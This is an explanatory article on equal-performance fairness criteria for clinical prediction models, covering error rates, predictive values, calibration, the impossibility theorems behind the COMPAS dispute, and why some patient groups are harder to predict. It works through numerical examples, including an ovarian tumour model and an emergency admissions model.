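# Equal performance across patient groups as a standard of fairness for clinical AI: why it often cannot be met, and the trade-offs that follow

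## What does it mean for a clinical model to perform equally well for every group?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Equal performance across patient groups is a common standard of fairness for such models. It requires a model to work as well for women as for men, or for Black patients as for white patients. Hospitals, regulators and researchers have good reasons to want this, but a model often cannot meet the standard, and whether it does depends on what "work as well" means.

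### From patient data to a flag

Some clinical models are short regression equations that combine a handful of measurements, and others are neural networks that process a whole scan or electrocardiogram. Both produce a risk score, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the patient has or will have the condition. To act on the score, a clinician also needs a decision threshold. Patients whose scores are above the threshold are flagged and usually get a further test or treatment.

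Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery when the risk is 10 per cent or more. Anyone who adopts that threshold accepts up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer, and so in effect judges the operation's benefit to a woman with cancer to be nine times its harm to a woman without. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced reasonable thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent, so the patients flagged can differ considerably even when the scores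 are the same.

Once there is a threshold, every patient falls into one of four boxes. This is how ADNEX did at 10 per cent among 894 women with an ovarian tumour:

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of patients who have the condition, here 434 of 894, or 49 per cent. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model misses, here 20 of the 434 women with cancer, or 5 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, here 164 of 460, or 36 per cent. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. The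 positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72 per cent.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, and the two have the same numerator, the number of women with cancer whom the model flags. Sensitivity divides that number by all women with cancer, while positive predictive value divides it by all flagged women. On the day of the decision, the surgeon knows which women were flagged, but nobody can tell which women have cancer.

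Unlike these figures, net benefit accounts for how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless operation. It is the number of true positives minus the weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. The weight is the odds at the threshold, which is one ninth at 10 per cent. For ADNEX this comes to 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9), or 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have scored 0.43. The difference is equivalent to correctly treating about 14 more cancers per thousand women, with no additional needless surgery.

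### Measures that need no threshold

Three other measures evaluate the scores themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of women with and without cancer gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even if women at extreme risk then fell below the threshold.

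A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the condition, so that 20 per cent of patients with a score of 20 per cent have it. A model can rank patients very well and still understate their risk. ADNEX did this among the 894 women, who had 23 per cent more cancers than its scores implied.

The Brier score, or mean squared error, is sensitive to both faults. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a patient with the condition and 0 for a patient without, and lower is better. For a score of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 if the tumour is malignant and 0.81 if it is benign. The Brier score also depends on the base rate. A model that gives every patient the base rate has a Brier score of 0.25 where half the patients have the condition, but 0.09 where a tenth do. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have very different Brier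 scores even if the model does not distinguish between patients within either group.

### The competing criteria

A fairness criterion based on equal performance requires one of these quantities to be the same in every group. Below, Y = 1 means that the patient has the condition, D = 1 means that the model flags the patient, S is the risk score, A is the patient's group, and a and b are any two groups.

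Equalised odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who worked with credit scores rather than patients. It requires that, once the true outcome is fixed, the decision does not depend on the group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1 this is equal sensitivity, and with y = 0 it is equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker form, equal opportunity, which keeps only the half about sensitivity:

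P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

In a lending example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Similarly, patients who have a disease should have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group. Equalised odds is appealing partly because a perfect model always satisfies it, and it becomes easier to satisfy as a model becomes more accurate. A developer who has to meet it has a reason to collect better data on the patients for whom the model does badly.

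Predictive parity starts from the flag instead of the disease. It requires an equal positive predictive value, so that a flag means the same thing whoever the patient is:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b).

Calibration within groups extends the idea from the flag to every value of the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every group a and every score s.

A model can be calibrated within each group and still lack predictive parity. Suppose the threshold for flagging a patient is 10 per cent, and flagged patients mostly have risks near 60 per cent in one group and near 20 per cent in another. Even if every score is accurate, a flag is correct about three times as often in the first group as in the second.

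Textbooks classify equalised odds and equal opportunity as "separation" criteria, and predictive parity and calibration within groups as "sufficiency" criteria. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, connect this distinction to a difference in viewpoint. Equalised odds compares people with the same actual outcome, which is closer to how the people being assessed would see the matter. A decision-maker who does not yet know the outcome can only compare people who received the same decision, as predictive parity does.

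Demographic parity leaves the outcome out altogether and asks for equal shares of each group to receive a flag:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity would rule out even a perfect model wherever the outcome is more common in one group. It would also allow a decision-maker to select carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the same percentage of each was selected. The first objection is a serious one in medicine, because diseases differ in frequency between groups. *What is Fair?*, a review of fairness definitions for health by Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), gives the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women than in men. The review found that demographic parity was used infrequently in health.

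Finally, AUROC parity asks that the model rank patients equally well within each group:

Performing equally well for groups a and b can mean that AUROC(a) = AUROC(b), where a group's AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, both drawn from that group.

One can set the same kind of requirement for the Brier score, accuracy, or nearly any other quantity that can be calculated for each group. Gao and colleagues count over two dozen proposed definitions of fairness.

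These conditions require only equality, so a useless model can satisfy each of them. A model that flags every patient has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of 100 per cent in every group, so it meets equalised odds. A model that gives each patient the base rate of their group is calibrated within groups, though it cannot distinguish between patients in the same group. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 in every group. People who ask for equal performance presumably want good performance too, but they have to specify that separately.

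### Why equal performance became the usual test

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), an influential paper for doctors, distinguishes three things that a fair model might equalise. Equal outcomes means that patients in each group benefit equally from the model's use or, in a stronger version, that existing gaps in health also shrink. Equal performance means the model is equally accurate for each group. Equal allocation, also called demographic parity, means each group gets a proportionate share of whatever the model allocates.

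Rajkomar and colleagues called equal outcomes "the most critical aspect of fairness", and it is hard to disagree. But nobody can easily know beforehand how a tool will change the health of different groups, whereas a developer can compute sensitivity by group from existing records before the tool is used on patients. Unequal performance could also plausibly lead to unequal outcomes. Rajkomar and colleagues imagined a model that warns hospital staff of patients about to deteriorate, trained on too few African American patients. If its sensitivity were lower for those patients, staff who relied on the alerts would miss more of them. If its positive predictive value were lower, staff would see more false alarms for those patients and might learn to ignore their alerts, including the correct ones.

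Equal allocation is also useful, mainly where the records themselves may be unreliable. Suppose a hospital uses doctors' past decisions to train a model that decides which patients with chest pain should go straight to cardiac catheterisation, and those doctors sent African American women too rarely. A model that accurately predicted those decisions would repeat the neglect, and measuring its performance against the same records would not reveal the problem.

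Researchers have mostly assessed fairness as equal performance. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 papers and found that 93 per cent judged fairness by comparing groups. Of those, about 80 per cent used measures of performance and 31 per cent used measures of allocation (some used both). All 467 relied on retrospective data, which probably explains some of the preference for performance measures, because researchers can calculate an error rate from old records but cannot learn from them how a new tool will affect patients' health.

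Equal performance does not guarantee equal outcomes, as Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledged. The treatment given after a model flags a patient may work less well in one group, or clinicians who know a model's weakness may compensate by being more vigilant. A model that performs comparably in every group can still widen inequity if only well-resourced academic centres have it, according to *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review of 23 studies.

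### Equal in what respect?

"Equal performance" can mean several different requirements. Rajkomar and colleagues listed three: equal sensitivity, equal sensitivity and specificity, and equal positive predictive value. A model may meet one and fail another. The literature is not always careful about these definitions. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) reasonably describes a fair clinical model as one that performs similarly for different types of patients, but its table of formal definitions gives equalised odds as "same AUROC", which is a different condition from the one Hardt and colleagues defined.

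*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested four models that predict whether patients will stay in medication treatment for opioid use disorder or leave early. AUROC was broadly similar across groups defined by race, ethnicity and age. True positive and false positive rates at the chosen threshold still differed between groups, so the models were close to fair by AUROC parity but not by equalised odds.

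AUROC does not show whether a model systematically over- or underestimates the risk in a group. Suppose ADNEX ranked women equally well in two groups, but every score in one group was half what it should be. The AUROCs would be identical, yet a woman in that group with a true risk of 16 per cent would get a score of 8 per cent, fall below the threshold and miss the advanced operation. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) raises this problem for skin cancer detection, where recent comparisons of models across groups have relied on AUROC and related metrics.

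One response is to report several measures side by side. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports four, including the gap in AUROC, calibration error by group and the "equalised odds difference". The last is the gap between groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. If the true positive rate is 90 per cent in one group and 80 per cent in another, and the false positive rates are 30 and 35 per cent, the equalised odds difference is 10 percentage points. *KAISEN* explicitly does not claim to satisfy all four criteria at once.

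Equal performance may be impossible for two separate reasons. First, when the base rate of the outcome differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy equalised odds together with predictive parity or calibration within groups. Second, outcomes are harder to predict in some groups than in others, so even the best model that could be built from the available measurements may perform unequally on a single agreed measure.

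## Why can error rates and predictive values not be equal at the same time?

In 2016, equalised odds and predictive parity were the competing standards in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as low-risk about half as often. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both races, so the tool met predictive parity. Other researchers found that COMPAS also met the standard of calibration.

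Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both races, and it met predictive parity at any "high-risk" cut-off of 4 or more on its ten-point scale. Its error rates differed between the races at every cut-off, including the 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. Within two years, 51 per cent of the Black defendants reoffended, against 39 per cent of the white defendants. Chouldechova proved that this difference in base rates alone made unequal error rates unavoidable for any tool that met predictive parity.

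### The equation behind the dispute

The proof is a matter of counting, and it works for patients as well as for defendants. Take a group of N patients with base rate p. There are pN patients with the condition, and the model flags all of them except the share it misses, so the number of true positives is pN × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. There are (1 − p)N patients without the condition, so the number of false positives is (1 − p)N × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Among flagged patients, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Therefore

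(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This equation holds for any rule that sorts patients into flagged and unflagged, including a doctor's unaided judgement. Any three of its four quantities determine the fourth, and the developer of a model cannot control p. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so their false positive rates differ by the same factor as their odds of disease, p/(1 − p).

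Suppose the base rate of an illness is 20 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, with 1,000 patients in each group. A model has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a positive predictive value of 80 per cent in both. In group A, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 ill patients. Since these make up 80 per cent of all flags, there must also be 40 false alarms, which is 5 per cent of the 800 healthy patients. In group B, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 ill patients and raises 100 false alarms, which is 20 per cent of the 500 healthy patients, so a healthy patient in group B is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group A.

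Now make the error rates equal instead, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent in both groups. Group A has 160 true positives and 80 false ones, so a flag is right 67 per cent of the time. Group B has 400 true positives and 50 false ones, so a flag is right 89 per cent of the time. There is also a third option, which is to equalise the positive predictive value and the false positive rate and let sensitivity vary:

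| Equal in both groups | Left to differ | Group A (base rate 20%) | Group B (base rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, sensitivity 80% | False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Sensitivity 80%, false positive rate 10% | PPV | 67% | 89% |
| PPV 80%, false positive rate 5% | Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |

The last row is probably the least attractive, because the model would miss four in five ill patients in the group where the disease is most common.

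Error rates and PPV can both be equal across groups in two cases. The first is when the base rates are equal. The second is when the model raises no false alarms, because then PPV is 100 per cent and both sides of the equation are zero. Such a model could still miss a fifth of the ill patients in each group. An unflagged patient would then have a 5 per cent chance of disease in group A but a 17 per cent chance in group B.

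### The same conflict in risk scores

One might hope to avoid the problem by giving doctors the risk score and leaving out the threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work either. They considered three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. Patients with the condition have the same average score in both groups.
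3. Patients without the condition have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions are the equivalent of equalised odds for scores. If one group's healthy patients have higher scores on average than the other's, the model rates them as higher risk although they are equally healthy. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

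The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of patients with the condition and x the average score of patients without it. A group's overall average score is then py + (1 − p)x. Calibration makes that average equal to the base rate, because in every set of patients with the same score, the score matches the share who have the condition. So py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

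Conditions 2 and 3 require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, rearranging the equation gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is 1, then x must be 0, so every ill patient has a score of 100 per cent and every healthy patient a score of 0. All the conditions can therefore be met only when the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

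In the running example, if ill patients have an average score of 60 per cent in both groups, the formula gives healthy patients an average score of 10 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. When the model cannot tell whether a patient is ill, a calibrated score depends on how often similar patients are ill, which is more often in group B. Healthy patients who resemble ill ones therefore get higher scores in group B, unless the model is never uncertain.

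Kleinberg and colleagues gave a medical example. Suppose that more women than men carry some disease, and a test estimates each person's probability of being a carrier. Then at least one of three things must be true: the estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. This holds whatever the biology of the disease or the design of the test, and whether or not the test is given the patient's sex. It would also hold for estimates made by experienced doctors.

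When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but doing so may still be difficult. A score that gives every patient the base rate always meets them, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between patients. The most accurate score available may still violate conditions 2 and 3, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that any score meeting all three must then be less accurate.

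### How large does the conflict have to be?

An impossibility theorem only rules out perfection. A hospital would want to know whether the unavoidable gap is half a percentage point or twenty, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supplied a formula for it. They assumed that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. Writing MSE for the mean squared error (the Brier score), they proved that

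w₁B₁ + w₀B₀ + C = MSE × (b₁ − b₀).

B₁ is the difference in average score between group B and group A among patients with the condition, and B₀ is the same difference among patients without it. C measures miscalibration within groups by adding up the differences between the two groups' disease rates at each score, with more weight on scores that are common in both groups. On the right-hand side, b₁ is group B's share of the patients with the condition, and b₀ is its share of the patients without it. The weight w₁ is the proportion of all patients who have the condition, multiplied by group A's share of those patients and by group B's share, and w₀ is the same product for patients without the condition.

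If groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with base rates of 20 and 50 per cent, group B contributes 500 of the 700 ill patients (71 per cent) and 500 of the 1,300 healthy ones (38 per cent), a difference of 0.33. If the mean squared error is 0.10, the right-hand side is about 0.033.

That number looks small, but the weights are small too. If the score is calibrated within both groups, C is zero. If the remaining imbalance is also the same size for ill and healthy patients, then with w₁ at 0.071 and w₀ at 0.154, average scores must be about 15 percentage points higher in group B than in group A, among both the ill and the healthy. If the average scores are instead perfectly balanced, C must account for the whole 0.033. Its weights add up to at most 0.25, so disease rates among patients with the same score must differ between the groups by at least 13 percentage points on average. A doctor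 who knew this would have good reason to read the same score differently depending on the patient's group.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly, because if all the terms on the left are zero, either the squared error is zero or the base rates are equal. The formula also shows that halving the squared error halves the total, so in this respect accuracy and fairness go together. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data with more and more features, both the error and the total fell. Methods designed to reduce one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they often raised the total as well by making the scores less accurate.

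The terms in the total can be positive or negative, so miscalibration against one group can cancel an imbalance against the other. The total can therefore be near zero even when there are large violations in opposite directions. Elzayn and Goldin describe such offsets as a consequence of the arithmetic and take no position on whether they are ethically acceptable. Their formula gives the minimum unfairness that must appear in some form, and a badly built model can have much more.

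### An example from an emergency department

Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, developed a model that predicts, two hours after a patient arrives, whether the hospital will admit them. They tested it on 77,481 visits to a hospital in Boston and reported the results by age and by sex, with the same decision threshold of 35 per cent for everyone:

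| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (admitted) | 31.5% | 56.2% | 38.4% | 43.0% |
| Sensitivity | 74.7% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| False positive rate | 31.6% | 43.8% | 34.1% | 35.9% |
| PPV | 52.0% | 71.7% | 59.3% | 63.2% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The model ranks patients about equally well in all four groups, but every measure that depends on the threshold differs by at least 12 points between younger and older patients. The model is more likely to flag older patients than younger ones, whether or not they need admission.

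Şakiroğlu and Çolak then tried a separate threshold for each age group, 27 per cent for younger patients and 48 per cent for older ones. This nearly equalised the error rates. Sensitivity was 80 per cent for younger patients and 82 per cent for older ones, and the false positive rates were 34 and 36 per cent. They did not report the positive predictive values at these thresholds, but Chouldechova's equation gives 52 per cent for younger patients and 74 per cent for older ones. The gap in positive predictive value between the two groups grew from 20 points to 22.

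Predictive parity would have been no easier to reach. Raising the younger patients' predictive value to 72 per cent while still identifying three-quarters of those who need admission would have meant cutting their false positive rate from 32 to under 14 per cent. That would take a better model, because a threshold strict enough to cut the false positive rate would also lower sensitivity.

The conflict is barely noticeable between women and men. Their base rates are less than five points apart, and so are all the other measures in the table, without any adjustment. The model's mean squared error was 0.185 and its scores were close to calibrated overall, so Elzayn and Goldin's formula gives a total of about 0.044 for age and 0.009 for sex. The conflict is therefore about five times as large for age as for sex, even though the model and its accuracy are the same in both comparisons.

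### Allowing small differences

People who ask for equal performance are unlikely to insist on exact equality. Suppose the base rates in two groups are 30 and 40 per cent, and a model has a sensitivity of 80 per cent in both. If the positive predictive values are 78 and 82 per cent, the false positive rates are about 10 and 12 per cent. The theorem still holds, but few people would call this model unfair because of differences this small.

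Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly meets the three conditions, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. But even if the conditions hold to within 1 per cent, their bound allows base rates to differ by about 10 points. At a tolerance of 5 per cent it allows about 32 points, which covers most of the differences a hospital is likely to meet. The theorem therefore does not rule out an acceptable model within these limits, though one may still not exist.

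Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for such models. They divided every rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value that were arithmetically possible and similar enough across two groups. When they allowed differences of up to 5 points between the groups, they found many solutions for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. They found more when predictive values were high, which fits Elzayn and Goldin's result about accuracy.

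Solutions were also more common when base rates were near 50 per cent. There were more solutions for base rates of 40 and 50 per cent than for 10 and 20 per cent, although both pairs differ by 10 percentage points. This may be because Chouldechova's equation uses the odds of disease rather than the base rate itself. Going from 40 to 50 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies them by 2.25. Many of the conditions worth predicting in medicine are uncommon, so solutions are likely to be rarer for them.

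Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets on school examinations, loans, diabetes and other subjects, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping. In 29 of them, some number of people could be selected so that all three measures were nearly equal. One of the three exceptions was a German examination in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones. In the diabetes data, from 520 patients at a hospital in Bangladesh, 90 per cent of the women and 45 per cent of the men had the disease. The three measures could be nearly equal there only if no more than about a tenth of the patients were flagged.

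These results are encouraging, but one reason to discount them somewhat is that the computer selected patients using their true outcomes. It showed that a suitable set of patients exists, but a model that sees only symptoms and test results may be unable to find it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate, open problem. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method for this problem that adjusts an existing model's outputs to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. In their experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance.

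Second, a fixed tolerance in percentage points is lenient when the rates are low. False positive rates of 2 and 6 per cent are within 5 points of each other, yet healthy patients in one group are three times as likely to get a false alarm. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned a ratio of two to one. This leniency may also partly explain why flagging few people helps, since sensitivity and false positive rates are then low in every group and cannot differ by many points.

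Equal performance is even harder to achieve when the population is divided more finely. Base rates differ at least as much among older women, older men, younger women and younger men as they do between older and younger people, and usually more, so a tolerance that can be met for two groups may be impossible to meet for four.

### Applying the criteria at different stages

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies when a single output must meet all the fairness criteria. Many clinical tools have two outputs, a score and a flag. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) points out that the score can often be calibrated while the flag has equal error rates across groups.

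A calibrated score can produce a given set of flags at a single threshold if, in every group, the share of patients with the condition is at least the threshold among those flagged and below it among those not flagged. In the earlier example, sensitivity is 80 per cent and specificity is 90 per cent in both groups. In group A, 67 per cent of flagged patients and 5 per cent of unflagged patients are ill. In group B, the figures are 89 and 18 per cent. If the model gives each patient the percentage for their group and flag status as a score, the scores are calibrated, because each one equals the share of patients with that score who are ill. Any threshold between 18 and 67 per cent then produces the same flags, with equal error rates.

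This does not contradict the theorem, because the second of its three conditions is not met. The average score of ill patients is 54 per cent in group A and 75 per cent in group B. Error rates at a threshold depend only on which side of it each score falls, so they can be equal even when the average scores differ.

This flag would not work at a threshold of 10 per cent, which surgeons commonly use with the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. The unflagged patients in group B have an 18 per cent risk, so a calibrated score would have flagged them. At that threshold, a model would need higher sensitivity and more false alarms, and it might not be accurate enough to reach those error rates in both groups. As the threshold gets very low or very high, the only solutions left are to flag everyone or to flag no one. More informative data widens the range of workable thresholds.

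Reich and Vijaykumar applied the idea to COMPAS and produced calibrated scores whose high-risk ratings had equal error rates for Black and white defendants. The method makes scores less precise. A score with only two values per group discards most of the model's information about individual patients, and although their algorithm keeps as much detail as it can, it has to change some people's scores at random. The method also doesn't achieve predictive parity, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. In the example, a flag is still right 67 per cent of the time in group A and 89 per cent in group B. They reconciled equal error rates with calibration of the score, whereas Northpointe's criterion requires the flag to have the same predictive value in each group.

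### Outcomes that are not simply yes or no

The theorems so far assume that a patient either has the condition or does not. For outcomes on a scale, such as length of stay or severity of disease, Elzayn and Goldin found that the conflict can disappear.

In a clinical version of their counterexample, severity runs from 0 to 100 and is spread evenly over the patients, and a test shows only whether a patient is above or below 50. The best prediction is 75 for patients above and 25 for patients below. Group B makes up 90 per cent of the patients in the upper half, and group A makes up 90 per cent of those in the lower half, but within each half, severity is distributed identically in both groups. Average severity is then 70 in group B and 30 in group A, and the predictions are far from perfect. Even so, patients with the same prediction have the same average severity in both groups, and patients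 with the same severity get the same prediction whichever group they are in.

The example depends on an unusual jump in the prediction, from 25 to 75 as severity crosses 50, whereas real models tend to pull predictions towards the average. Elzayn and Goldin proved that the impossibility returns if group B's share of patients never falls (or never rises) as severity rises, and the average prediction changes no faster than severity itself. Those conditions seem likely to be common. The original theorems also apply once a hospital turns the scale into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will stay longer than a week.

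*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes another assumption, that base rates are fixed. It covers settings where people respond to how an algorithm classifies them, so that rewards and penalties can change how many people in each group comply with a rule. If base rates become equal as a result, equalised odds and predictive parity can both hold. When compliance is systematically more burdensome for one group, this requires different rewards or penalties for the two groups, which raises another fairness problem. The idea has limited use in medicine because incentives might affect whether patients keep appointments, but not whether they have a tumour.

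### Longer lists of criteria

Another response is to audit a model against many criteria instead of one particular pair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that if the data of two groups differ in any way, then however many criteria a model satisfies, it always violates another. The paper also recounts how, long before COMPAS, researchers on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all hold together.

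Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share of patients flagged. An arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions can represent the whole difference between the groups' data, and a direction in that space can represent each criterion. A criterion is satisfied when its direction is at right angles to the arrow. If the groups' data differ, a criterion that points along the arrow is therefore violated, even when every criterion on a finite list is satisfied. For example, two groups of patients can have the same average age but a different spread of ages. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference, and comparing the spreads as well could still miss a difference in the shape of the distributions.

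Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal. It guarantees that some further criterion fails, but not that the failure matters. Men and women differ in their average haemoglobin, for example, and a criterion that detected this difference would be "violated" without any patient being worse off. Matsui Smola and Smola treat differences in the data as the source of unfairness, which is too broad for medical data. Their theorem is a good reason not to call a model certified fair because it has passed a list of tests, but it gives no reason to think that every model is unfair in a way that matters.

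They also gave new proofs of older results that involve demographic parity. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score cannot satisfy more than one of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups (demographic parity), the same distribution among patients with the same outcome (equalised odds), and the same risk at each score. For a flag, the conflict between the first two follows from the share of a group that the model flags, which is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same sensitivity and FPR, their flagged shares differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (sensitivity − FPR). The shares can then be equal only if sensitivity equals FPR, which means the model flags healthy patients as often as ill ones.

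The same calculation also limits approximate solutions. Sensitivity minus the false positive rate cannot exceed the sum of the gap in flagged shares and the larger of the two gaps in error rates, divided by the gap in base rates. With base rates of 20 and 50 per cent and a tolerance of 5 points for each kind of gap, the limit is 0.10/0.30, or 33 points. The model with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false positive rate has a difference of 70 points, more than twice the limit. It flags 24 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B, a gap of 21 points.

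## Why is the same prediction harder for some groups than for others?

When two groups have the same base rate, a model can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across them. It may still perform unequally, because its input measurements can be more informative about the disease in one group than in the other.

In a hypothetical example, groups C and D each have 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease. In group C, the available measurements sort the patients into 500 with a risk of 10 per cent and 500 with a risk of 90 per cent. In group D, the same measurements sort them only into 500 with a risk of 30 per cent and 500 with a risk of 70 per cent. The best possible model gives each patient that risk as a score.

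For a patient with a 10 per cent risk, the score is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 once in ten, so the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. For any risk r, this error is r(1 − r), which is 0.09 for everyone in group C and 0.21 for everyone in group D.

The AUROC also differs. If we pick one ill and one healthy patient at random from group C, the ill patient has the higher score 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and they tie 18 per cent of the time. Counting a tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. In group D the figures are 49 and 42 per cent, so the AUROC is 0.70.

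| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest possible squared error | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate, threshold 50% | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate, threshold 20% | 90% and 10% | 100% and 100% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, so a doctor can take each one at face value, but they are less informative in group D. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the model misses three times as many ill patients in group D as in the other group. At 20 per cent, it misses none in group D, but only because it flags everyone. So the group whose disease is harder to predict may suffer from missed diagnoses or from false alarms, depending on the threshold.

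Ill patients score 24 points lower on average in group D than in group C, and healthy patients score 24 points higher. These imbalances cancel in Elzayn and Goldin's formula, so its total is zero.

### Three sources of error

Real models also make avoidable errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed how to separate these from the unavoidable ones, and Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, applied the idea to medicine. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of patients. For a patient with given measurements, let r be the true risk, ŷ the score from one of these models, and m the average score from all of them. Then, within each group,

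expected squared error = average of (m − r)² + average of (ŷ − m)² + average of r(1 − r).

The first term is the squared estimator bias, which measures how far the models' average score is from the true risk. The second is the estimator variance, which measures how much the score depends on which patients were in the training sample. The third is the irreducible error, also known as noise or Bayes error, which remains even if every score equals the true risk.

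Suppose a patient in group D has a true risk of 30 per cent. Half the models give a score of 30 per cent and the other half give 50 per cent, so the average score is 40 per cent. The squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.01 and the irreducible error is 0.21, so the total expected error is 0.23. A perfect training procedure would remove only the bias and variance, which make up less than a tenth of that total.

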